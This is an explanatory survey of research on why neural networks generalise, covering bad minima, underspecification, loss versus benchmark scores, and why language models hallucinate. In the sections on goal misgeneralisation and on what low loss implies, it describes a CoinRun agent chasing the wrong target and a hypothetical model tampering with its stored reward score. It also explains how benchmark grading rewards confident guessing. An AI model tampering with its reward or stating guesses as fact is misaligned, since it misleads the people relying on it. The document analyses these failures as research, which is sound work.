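Random labels change the task, so they do not by themselves establish that a network can fit the *true* labels and generalise badly. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such networks by choosing where training starts:

1. Make several copies of each training image, and blank out a random subset of the pixels in each copy.
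2. Give every copy its own random label.
3. Train the network on these copies until it fits them all.
4. Continue training from those weights on the original images with their true labels.

They call the weights after step 3 an adversarial initialisation. Making these weights doesn't require the true labels. In step 4, plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy about as fast as it did from an ordinary random start, but test accuracy was much lower, by as much as 40 points across the networks and datasets they tried. For ResNet18, a standard image network, it fell from 84.8% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

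(Since cross-entropy has no finite minimum here, "global minimum" means weights with a training loss close to zero.)

Liu and colleagues then added three common techniques, separately and together: data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images), an ℓ₂ penalty on the weights, and momentum.

| Technique | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, adversarial start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
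| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| ℓ₂ penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and ℓ₂ | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| ℓ₂ and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Any one of the techniques removes most of the damage, and any two together remove nearly all of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had understood, because it steers training away from bad regions long before the network fits the data.

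The momentum row weakens that conclusion. Momentum adds no penalty to the loss and leaves the data unchanged, but it alone narrows the gap to 0.2 points. With momentum at 0.9 and the learning rate unchanged, steps in a consistent direction grow to ten times their normal size, so the network may have escaped because its steps were larger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unusually large learning rates might also let plain SGD escape, so they kept to standard schedules.

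Their distance measurements also need careful interpretation, because they divide the distance between the starting and final weights by the length of the final weight vector. From the adversarial start, ResNet18 moved 0.21 by this measure under plain SGD and 12.4 with all three techniques. A ratio of 12.4 is possible only if the starting vector was more than 11 times as long as the final one, so much of the difference reflects a shorter final vector. Relative to the length of the starting vector, the distances are about 0.2 and 1. Plain SGD still stayed much closer to the bad start, as they say, but by a factor of about five instead of sixty.

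For a linear classifier on separable data, the influence of the starting weights eventually fades as descent approaches the maximum-margin direction. In these deep networks, that influence was still large after 350 passes over the data. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) reports the same effect in two-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Networks pre-trained for longer on random labels generalised worse after 200 passes over the true labels and were more sensitive to changes in their inputs.

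Nobody would choose such a starting point in practice, but the experiment shows that bad solutions exist and that SGD does not always avoid them. SGD's implicit bias therefore cannot fully explain why ordinary training generalises so well.

### The optimiser or the network family

Perhaps ordinary training avoids solutions that generalise poorly because they are rare. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise well take up most of the weight space in which the training error is zero, so almost any method of finding a fit would find a good one. One test is to draw weights at random instead of using gradient descent, keep the draws that fit the training data, and measure how well those networks generalise.

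Chiang and colleagues did this and reported that guessed networks generalised about as well as trained ones with a similar normalised loss. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the network's scores are so large that the gradients almost vanish as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. At a margin of 20, for example, the slope of the logistic loss is about two billionths. SGD in effect stops there, with the decision boundary still close to some of the examples.

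With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, guessed networks averaged 82.8% test accuracy and SGD with the original initialisation averaged 83.6%. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network improved SGD's results but hardly affected guessing, which suggests that the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Extra depth hurt both methods to a similar degree, so Peleg and Hein attribute its effect to the architecture.

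Guessing is feasible only with very little data. If each guess assigned labels by coin flip, matching 32 two-way labels would take about four billion tries. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reached 600 images in ten classes with a method from statistical physics. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and took a random walk through the possible networks, flipping a few weights at a time. The walk estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is less likely to accept a move towards combinations that many networks share, and it adjusts its estimates until it visits all the combinations in its range about equally often. Some runs took more than three weeks.

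The table gives their base model's test accuracy on MNIST. The column for random fits gives the most common accuracy among networks that fit every training image.

| Training images | Random fit | Gradient descent on all images at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

SGD's advantage shrinks from 27.4 points to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture increasingly takes its place as the amount of data grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of another group, who used much more data and found that typical networks that fit the training data generalised about as well as trained ones.

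The evidence for the trend is weaker than it first appears. In three of the six combinations of network and dataset, SGD's advantage grew slightly between 300 and 600 images. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. In the table, a random fit makes 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent when both use 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both use 600. The ratio against SGD does fall, from 1.6 to 1.4, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the ratios against both methods fall. The networks are also small, with weights that can take only two values, and nobody has made the same measurement on a large modern network.

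Theory supports both sides. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D, with its weights drawn uniformly from all bounded settings that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d closely matches the true function, then with high probability the large network's error rate is at most about

w × d × W × D / n

ignoring constants and logarithms. An "error" here means missing the true value by more than a small tolerance. The reason is that a large network can reproduce a small one in a huge number of ways, because most of its weights can vary without changing the output much. Good solutions therefore fill far more space than bad ones once there are enough data. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product is 300,000, while the network has about 10 million weights.

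A preference for good solutions can therefore exist without help from the optimiser, but only if a small network can explain the data. This is the kind of assumption about the world that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is necessary. Madhow and Wang extend the result to wrong labels, but with a much weaker guarantee. If a share ε of the labels is corrupt, the bound on the error rate is roughly W × ε, where W is the width. With a width of 1,000 and 1% of labels corrupt, the bound is 10, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

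In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) give what they believe is the first proof that guessing can be worse than gradient descent. They study matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, and show that guessing generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as the number of layers increases. Peleg and Hein had found that extra depth made guessing worse, and Pakman and colleagues had found that extra width made it better, so the effects of width and depth seem to depend on the setting.

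Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volume of weight space that particular solutions occupy. They moved a trained network's weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far the weights could go in each before the training loss passed a threshold. With a million weights, a distance only 1% greater in every direction multiplies the volume by about 10⁴³²¹.

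In one set of experiments, researchers made bad solutions by adding mislabelled images to the training set, then measured them on the loss for the original images alone. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these solutions typically occupied much less parameter space than ordinary ones, even when the mislabelled images amounted to only about 3% of the original set. This is a plausible reason why ordinary training misses them. But good solutions can be small too. Those found by training on a larger, correctly labelled dataset also occupied less space when measured on the small dataset's loss, and they generalised far better. Random search would miss both kinds because they are so small.

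The network family alone does not explain how well a network generalises. Liu and colleagues used the same family and plain SGD in both runs, so the volume of good solutions in the whole weight space was the same, yet changing the starting weights lowered accuracy by 29 points. The outcome depends on which solutions training can reach from the starting weights, and on whether the steps are large enough, or the regularisation strong enough, to leave a bad region.

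### Shortcuts and underspecification

A held-out test set exposes all these bad solutions, but it may not detect failures caused by distribution shift. For example, a network may rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general, such as the grass behind most photographs of cows. If the held-out photographs come from the same source, the grass predicts the answer there too.

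A linear classifier is enough to show the problem. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, one for the animal's shape and one for the background. In the training data, both numbers have the same sign as the label y, which is +1 or −1, but the background number is three times as large in magnitude, so the input is (y, 3y). Weights in the direction (1, 0) use only the shape, and weights in the direction (0, 1) use only the background. Both classify every training image correctly, and the logistic loss approaches zero as the weights grow in either direction.

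When the weights start at zero, every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 3), so the classifier relies mostly on the background. It classifies every held-out image correctly. If the backgrounds are then reversed, the input becomes (y, −3y) and the score is proportional to y × (1 − 9) = −8y, so the classifier is wrong every time. A classifier that used only the shape would still be right every time, but both classifiers give the same answers on data from the original source.

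D'Amour and colleagues named this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics, in which infected people pass on a disease at rate β and recover at rate γ. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − γ, so early data determine only that difference.

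Suppose the transmission rate β exceeds the recovery rate γ by 0.1 per day. If β is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, the epidemic eventually infects about 80% of the population, but if β is 0.5 and γ is 0.4, it infects about 37%. The two models fit the early counts equally well, and a held-out sample of early counts would not distinguish them.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks. They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out images, but their accuracy on distorted images, such as pixelated ones, varied much more. Related differences appear between language models with the same pretraining loss, and between X-ray classifiers when they are used at a new hospital.

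Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined whether a model that performs well under one distribution shift also performs well under others. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset, then tested them on SNLI and seven other datasets. The table shows some of the results for the largest model in each family, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50%.

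| Test set | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT-30B checkpoints scored well enough on SNLI and MNLI to suggest that they had learned the task and could transfer it to new text, but the same checkpoints did no better than guessing on PAWS. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, like "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris". A model that relies on shared words would do badly on PAWS and on HANS, a dataset designed to expose superficial cues. The scores fit that explanation but do not prove it, since a low score alone doesn't identify the shortcut.

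The two models are also hard to rank. OPT-30B is 16 points better on SciTail and 20 points worse on PAWS, although the two models score within two points of each other on the original source. The difference on MNLI is smaller than the variation between runs.

Boglioni and colleagues then compared checkpoints within each training run. To account for better models tending to do better on everything, they first predicted each score on a shifted test set from the SNLI score at the same checkpoint, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. They checked whether a checkpoint that did unexpectedly well on one dataset also did unexpectedly well on another, and found no general pattern. The same pair of test sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. A good result under one shift is therefore weak evidence about performance under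 another. The models are old by the standards of 2026 and the study covers a single task, so the scores themselves are of little use for judging current systems.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In those experiments, poor performance after a shift looks like a loss of ability. An agent can also perform poorly because it keeps its abilities but uses them to reach the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with the video game CoinRun. The player runs and jumps through automatically generated levels, avoiding monsters and pits, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

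The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained agent still handled the obstacles well, but it often went past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the same actions and the same reward, so no reward-based update could favour one over the other.

The reward matched the researchers' goal of getting the agent to reach the coin, but following either rule earned it in the training levels. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of those levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. This fix requires someone to notice beforehand that the coin's position matters, which is easy in CoinRun but may be very hard in a task with thousands of such regularities.

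The experiment shows that the agent's behaviour under the shift is closer to "go to the end" than to "get the coin". This is a narrower finding than the common description that the agent learned the wrong goal. An agent with a habit of moving right and no internal representation of the end of the level could behave in the same way. The two explanations would lead to different predictions in a level where the end was on the left.

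### What low loss in training implies about behaviour elsewhere

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how much one can infer about a model from its having been selected for low loss. Some of them distinguish the loss from the model's goals. The training program calculates the loss and uses its gradient to update the weights. The trained model might also have low loss as a goal, but training it this way does not guarantee that.

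On this view, calling a loss function "aligned" with a goal such as writing good novels is confusing. It could mean that only good novels receive a low loss, or that training a particular network on a particular dataset with this loss produces a model that writes good novels. CoinRun's reward met a condition like the first, since only reaching the coin earned it, but training still produced an agent that ran past the coin. The phrase "a model that wants low loss" is also ambiguous. Such a model might try to make accurate predictions, or it might try to keep a low number in the computer memory that stores the loss. The proposed alternative is to describe the desired behaviour and then explain why the particular updates made in training should produce it.

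Defenders of this view reply that selection for low loss is still informative. Given enough time, SGD tends to correct behaviour that receives a high loss. If all bad behaviour would receive a high loss, the remaining worries are that optimisation might fail, or that a mistake might do catastrophic damage before training corrects it. A low loss across a broad range of training environments is also some reason to expect a low loss in others. They add that an alternative account should make better predictions about existing systems. They found they could predict the output of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fairly well by asking which next word would be the best guess on the training text, given the model's knowledge and reasoning ability.

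Part of the disagreement is about whether to consider every model that could achieve a low loss or only those that training is likely to produce. By one strict definition, a reward is aligned only if every model that maximises it behaves well. Even a reward for winning at noughts and crosses fails that test, because a model could maximise it by tampering with the stored score. In practice, training on that reward produces a program that plays noughts and crosses. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, SGD reached bad minima from weights that the researchers had prepared for the purpose, but ordinary random starts led to much better ones.

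The experiments support the reply if "broad" means varied in the respects that matter. CoinRun's training levels had many different layouts but always put the coin in the same position. The agent coped with new layouts but failed when the coin was placed elsewhere. Its high reward in training was therefore good evidence about how it would handle new layouts, but almost no evidence about how it would handle a new coin position.

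In the shape and background example, the loss approaches zero for both the good classifier and the bad one, so its value cannot predict which one training will produce, but the gradient can because it is a multiple of (1, 3) from the first step. For a large network, nobody can yet work out the result in advance like this, and the practical way to tell which of two rules it has learned is to test it on cases where the rules give different answers.

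## Experiments on language-model loss and later task performance

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. People then want it to do other tasks, such as solving equations, writing programs or answering questions. Researchers can score those tasks directly and check whether models with a lower loss on text also do better on them. Usually they do, but the exceptions are large enough to matter.

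### What an average over tokens can hide

The cross-entropy at each position in a text depends only on the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token, based on the preceding ones. The pretraining loss averages this over all positions, so the digit that makes a solution correct counts as much as a comma.

Suppose 1% of the tokens in a collection are results of calculations, and a model gives each correct result a probability of 0.5. Raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.59, but lowers the average loss by only 0.006. A model that stayed at 0.5 on calculations and multiplied its probabilities for all the other tokens by 1.006 would have the same average loss. On a problem that takes ten calculations in a row, the model at 0.9 gets all ten right 35% of the time, and the model at 0.5 does so 0.1% of the time.

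*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tracked the loss on each token separately, in models with 14 million to 472 million parameters, to measure how much change is hidden in the average loss. Early in training, the average loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly. During this slowdown, the typical size of the change in a token's loss, up or down, dropped only from 0.75 to 0.5, but the share of that change that cancelled out between tokens rose from 50% to 95%. With a typical change of 0.5 and 95% cancellation, the average loss falls by only 0.025, because increases averaging 0.24 per token offset most of the decreases, which average 0.26.

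A model's average loss can stay nearly flat while the set of tokens it predicts well changes greatly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts task scores from the losses on individual tokens instead of assuming, as is usual, that the average is enough.

### Equal pretraining loss, unequal scores

Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and training minimises their average loss. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that two minima with the same average loss can lie at different distances from the best weights for each source. For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and each source has the loss ½(w − m)² + c, where m is the best weight for that source and c is its lowest loss. The table compares two regions of weight space, each with its minimum at w = 0.

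| | Distant minima | Close minima |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight for each source | −1 and 1 | −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Lowest loss for each source | 0 | 0.495 |
| Average loss at w = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss on a new source whose best weight is twice as far out | 2 | 0.515 |

The training loss is the same in both regions, but the loss on the new source tends to be far lower where the minima are close. If the new source's best weight were exactly 0, the loss would instead be lower in the region with distant minima, at 0 against 0.495.

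Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that closeness helps on average when the losses are quadratic with the same curvature a and the new task is drawn at random from the same distribution as the K training sources. The expected loss on the new task then exceeds the expected training loss by aσ²/K, where σ² measures the spread of the sources' best weights. These conditions are strict, and a set of school mathematics problems is hardly a random draw from the same pool as web pages. With 50 sources, the predicted excess is only aσ²/50.

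Nexus changes the weight update to favour close minima. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of several batches, all measured at the same weights. Nexus instead has a copy of the model take a small step on each batch in turn, and uses the copy's total movement in place of the gradient. Each later gradient then reflects the earlier steps, which also pushes the weights towards values where the gradients of different batches agree. The method needs no extra passes through the model.

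They compared this with AdamW, a standard optimiser, on models of 130 million to 3 billion parameters. The table shows the largest model's results in three settings. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH contains harder competition problems, and the average covers eight benchmarks.

| Setting | Method | Pretraining loss | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | AdamW | 1.606 | 44% | 32% | 37.1% |
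| | Nexus | 1.602 | 59% | 40% | 40.3% |
| Twice as much text | AdamW | 1.591 | 54% | 33% | 38.0% |
| | Nexus | 1.588 | 62% | 33% | 41.7% |
| Different learning-rate schedule | AdamW | 1.526 | 60% | 32% | 41.0% |
| | Nexus | 1.528 | 59% | 41% | 43.4% |

The most striking result, a 15-point gain on GSM8K in the main run, shrinks to 8 points with more text and disappears under the other schedule. Individual scores also vary widely. The AdamW model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 32.8% to 23.4% when it was trained on twice as much text. The average gains are steadier, growing from 0.8 points in the smallest model to 3.2 in the largest. The loss on the benchmarks' correct answers is steadier still. Nexus lowered it by about 0.03 in all three settings, although the pretraining losses differed by at most 0.004. So the pretraining loss does miss something that matters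 for these tasks, but the 15-point gain is not a reliable measure of how much it misses.

The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained each finished model further on each task to find the nearest minimum, and measured the distance to it. For GSM8K the distance fell from 3.418 to 3.326, which would cut the excess loss by about 5% if the loss were quadratic. For MATH the distance fell by only 0.2%. GSM8K had the largest gain, yet its gradient agreed slightly less with that of the pretraining loss. At the strongest setting they tried, the gradients agreed most, but the pretraining loss rose to 1.622 and the average score dropped to 37.7%.

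Pretraining loss was a good guide to task performance across two ordinary optimisers, AdamW and Muon, although their implicit biases differ in theory. Compared with AdamW, Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised the average score by 2.3 points, and its curve of task loss against pretraining loss almost coincided with AdamW's. The method for which pretraining loss failed as a guide had been designed to improve task performance at equal loss, much as the image classifiers with the worst minima needed specially prepared starting weights.

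### Coverage, and why an average can improve while the tail worsens

Many uses of language models allow several attempts. In best-of-N sampling, the model produces N responses and a checker, such as a set of tests for a program, picks the best. Success then requires only that at least one of the N responses is good, so it depends on how often the model assigns good responses an extremely low probability.

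Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a quantity. Draw a prompt x and a response y from the data. Let π(y|x) be the probability of that response in the data and π̂(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Despite the name, lower is better, because this is the chance that the model gives a response from the data too little probability for it to appear reliably in N samples. If the data always contain the same response to a prompt and the model gives it a probability of 1/N, N samples contain it once on average, but more than a third of the time they do not contain it at all.

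The KL divergence, the reducible part of cross-entropy, is the mean logarithm of the same ratio. Coverage is the share of cases in which that logarithm reaches ln N. The mean can fall while this share grows. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of problem, each with one correct response. An early checkpoint (a saved copy of a model in training) gives the correct response a probability of 0.1 on all ten kinds. A later one gives it 0.9 on nine kinds and 0.0001 on the tenth.

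| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.30 | 1.02 |
| Cov_N for N = 100 | 0% | 10% |
| Success with 1 sample | 10% | 81% |
| Success with 100 samples | 99.997% | 90.1% |

The later checkpoint has less than half the KL divergence of the earlier one and is far better for someone who takes a single answer. It is worse for someone who can check a hundred, because it gives almost no probability to the correct response for one kind of problem.

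Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that KL divergence still limits Cov_N, which is at most the KL divergence divided by (ln N − 1). For the later checkpoint, this bound is 28%, while the true value is 10%. The bound becomes useless for long responses because KL divergence adds up over tokens. A 1,000-token response with a divergence of 0.02 per token has a total divergence of 20, so lowering the bound to 10% would take about 10⁸⁷ samples.

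Coverage can be much better than the KL divergence suggests. If an outcome occurs once in 1,000 cases, a training set of 500 has a 61% chance of missing it. The best-fitting model then gives the outcome a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But the model fails to cover only that outcome, so Cov_N is 0.1%. The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* generalises this case. It shows that next-token training finds a model whose coverage need not get worse as responses get longer, and that coverage improves faster with data than cross-entropy does. The theorem assumes that some model in the family matches the data exactly and that training reaches the lowest training loss. The guarantee for SGD gets worse with length unless training also rescales the gradients.

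Researchers tested these ideas by training models on a graph-reasoning task, which let them compare the models' probabilities with the true ones. KL divergence fell throughout training, while coverage at times got worse. For small N, the two measures predicted success about equally well. For large N, coverage was the better predictor, and lower cross-entropy could even go with lower success. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence led to lower success than choosing one through a tournament that compared checkpoints on estimates related to coverage. When the researchers tested responses of three lengths, the final KL divergence rose in proportion to length, but coverage did not change.

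This is a synthetic task, and nobody can repeat the measurement exactly on ordinary text because the true probability of a web page is unknown. But the experiment does show that loss and task scores can depend on different parts of the same distribution, so they can diverge for a reason unrelated to noisy benchmarks.

### Lower loss without better scores

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared two networks of the same standard design, each with 3 billion parameters and trained on 250 billion tokens. One was wide, with 128 layers, and the other was deep and narrow, with 512. The wide network ended with a clearly lower training loss but scored worse on GSM8K (35.3% against 38.1%) and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (51.5% against 52.9%).

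Over all fourteen benchmarks, though, the averages were 52.2% and 52.3%. The wide network did better on several tests, including LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, a task much like pretraining. The networks were also trained at different learning rates. The result is better evidence that a lower loss can fail to improve task performance than that it makes performance worse. Chen and Wei found the same mismatch with Keel, their new design for deep networks. At a low learning rate, Keel had a slightly higher training loss than the standard design but a higher average score, 50.5% against 49.5%.

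*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports a sharper reversal in models trained repeatedly on a fixed set of a billion tokens. One method, DiLoCo, trains several copies of a model separately for 32 steps and then combines their changes. The table shows results after 5,722 steps. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending of a short passage.

| Method | Validation loss | HellaSwag | Average of eight tasks |
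|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 512 sequences | 3.091 | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Batches of 1,024 | 3.122 | 43.2% | 45.6% |
| Batches of 1,024 with DiLoCo | 3.128 | 45.8% | 47.0% |

The models' order by HellaSwag accuracy is the reverse of their order by validation loss. The runs with larger batches also processed twice as much text. The model with the lowest validation loss also had the lowest loss on the correct HellaSwag endings, so loss and accuracy disagree even on the same questions. Accuracy depends on whether the model gives the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong ones. If a model lowers the probability of the correct ending from 0.020 to 0.015 and that of the best wrong one from 0.030 to 0.010, its loss on the correct ending rises, but its answer changes from wrong to right.

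A language model's loss may indicate little about some of its abilities. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) examined how small changes in architecture affect a model's ability to work with very long texts. Training loss correlated only slightly with that ability, both in pretraining and in the later stage that extends models to longer texts.

Longer pretraining can also make a model harder to adapt to new tasks. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports this effect, which it calls catastrophic overtraining, in models of several sizes and architectures. Past some point, further pretraining made them respond less well to fine-tuning and made their performance more fragile when their weights changed in other ways. The final pretraining loss doesn't reveal this problem, because it is measured only at the weights where training stopped. Suppose one model has a loss of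 2.00 and a curvature of 10 in some direction, and another, trained for longer, has a loss of 1.95 and a curvature of 40. Moving each a distance of 0.1 in that direction adds 0.05 to the first loss and 0.20 to the second. The model trained for longer then has the higher loss, at 2.15 against 2.05.

The same work's theoretical analysis implies that the damage is worst when the fine-tuning task conflicts with pretraining, and that regularising fine-tuning may not prevent it. Researchers do not yet know how much the optimiser, the data and the training objective contribute, so the effect does not yet provide a general rule for when to stop.

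### Where loss ranks models well

Several 2026 studies find a close relation between loss and task performance. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different methods for getting more out of limited data, all fell on a single curve of task performance against validation loss. On five easier benchmarks, performance was measured as average accuracy. On harder ones such as GSM8K, the models were too weak to score above chance, so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer instead, and the models again fell on a single curve. This second result is less surprising, because it links loss on one text to loss on another rather than to solved problems.

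*InfoLaw* (2026) finds a nearly linear relation between loss on benchmark data and performance, within the range of models it covers. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) finds that architectures with lower pretraining loss had higher combined scores on five benchmarks. It reports 0.786 as the correlation in one place and as the squared correlation in another. Loss would account for 62% of the variation in scores if 0.786 is the correlation, and 79% if it is the square.

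Min's own results also mostly support loss as a guide to task performance. Across models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, validation loss was lowest with batches of about 64 sequences. Task scores were also best at about that size wherever they formed a smooth enough curve to show a clear best point. Min describes the DiLoCo result as one of the few cases where loss and task scores consistently disagreed.

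The small models in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* give weaker evidence than they seem to that a lower loss goes with better task performance. All seven models trained on altered text (for instance, with some tokens replaced at random) had a lower loss than the baseline and a higher average score on five benchmarks. The model with the lowest loss had the second-highest score, and the best scorer had only the fourth-lowest loss. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between loss and score is about −0.59, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. But the models scored between 41.0% and 43.3%, and guessing would average about 40%, so they showed little ability on which to rank them.

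In the most carefully controlled test, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data from four companies' real tasks. They ran 224 combinations of model, dataset, learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning method, and graded the responses with an evaluation built for each task. With the model and method held fixed, the rank correlation between validation loss and quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. Both extremes came from Qwen3-8B, the weaker when training all the weights and the stronger when using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

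This test favoured loss because the training examples came from a process that revised each response until it passed the task's own evaluation. Text with a low loss was therefore, by design, text that would pass. Loss was less informative about general instruction-following, which was outside the four tasks. The rank correlation between the two was only −0.36 across eight checkpoints from two optimisers.

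The relation between loss and quality was also weaker across different families of models. O'Neill and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models before any fine-tuning. Within each family, lower loss went with higher quality on every dataset, although the Llama figures rest on only three models. With the families pooled, the correlation between loss and quality was −0.35. On some datasets, the Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size but still received lower quality scores. A developer can therefore rely on loss much more safely when choosing a learning rate for one model than when choosing between models from different companies.

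The choice of validation text can matter just as much. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) used loss on held-out training documents to predict the best batch size, then tested half that size as a check. After 2 trillion tokens, the smaller batch had the better average benchmark score, 64.4% against 64.0%. The paper then compared rankings of models by loss with rankings by benchmark score. The rankings agreed 42% of the time when loss was measured on the held-out training documents, 87% with selected web documents, 93% with benchmark data and 94% with selected code. Part of that increase comes from selection, because the code datasets were chosen for their agreement with programming benchmarks. The results still suggest that much of the mismatch comes from averaging loss over text that has little to do with the task, and that a developer who knows the task can reduce it by measuring loss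 on relevant text.

### False statements, and the reward for guessing

All of these comparisons measure success by benchmark scores, which is questionable when the task is to give people reliable information. Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining produces some of these falsehoods and that the usual way of grading models preserves them.

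Suppose the training texts often give people's birthdays, and a prompt asks for the birthday of someone whose date does not appear in them. The model cannot infer the date from the name, so it minimises its expected cross-entropy by spreading its probability evenly over 365 days, for a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. If it put 90% of its probability on "I don't know" and spread the rest evenly over the dates, its loss on a text that states the date would be about 8.2. Fitting the texts therefore teaches the model to give a date, even though a date picked at random from 365 would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

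Kalai and colleagues generalise the point by comparing generating statements with classifying them as true or false. If a model gave every true statement a higher probability than every false one, anyone could test whether a statement was true by checking whether its probability passed a threshold. Where the training data do not allow such a test to work, the model cannot reliably avoid false statements either. They conclude that hallucinations are ordinary classification errors and need no special explanation.

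The argument allows a model to reach the lowest possible population loss without producing falsehoods. If the texts in the population always give the correct birthday, a model that matched them exactly would give it too. The false dates are an estimation error, because the training examples do not determine the answer. More text that contains the fact would help, but more passes over the same text would not. A model that fits the texts perfectly will also reproduce any falsehoods they contain.

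Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage it. With right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, and an admission of ignorance scores 0. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses gives about 200 correct answers and 800 false ones, and it outscores a model that always admits ignorance and so gives no false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

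Deducting points for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With a deduction of 0.25, the 20% guess breaks even, and with a deduction of 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to be scored this way. They argue that adding separate tests for hallucination would not be enough, because the benchmarks that dominate public rankings would still reward guessing.

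The incentive to guess follows from arithmetic, but how much of the hallucination in current models it explains is an empirical question. A benchmark score affects models only when developers use it to choose between them, or use the same kind of grading as a reward in training. Guessing can also be useful. If a checker can recognise the right answer, 20 independent guesses with a 20% chance each will include it 98.8% of the time, and a model that declined to guess would be useless. For a reader who cannot check the answers, the same model gives, on average, four false answers for every true one.

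## Experiments that change the training signal and measure the intended task

Comparing trained models can show that loss and task performance are usually correlated, but the models tend to differ in other ways too. A more direct test is to train the same network on two different training signals and score both versions on the intended task.

### Weighting the costly mistake

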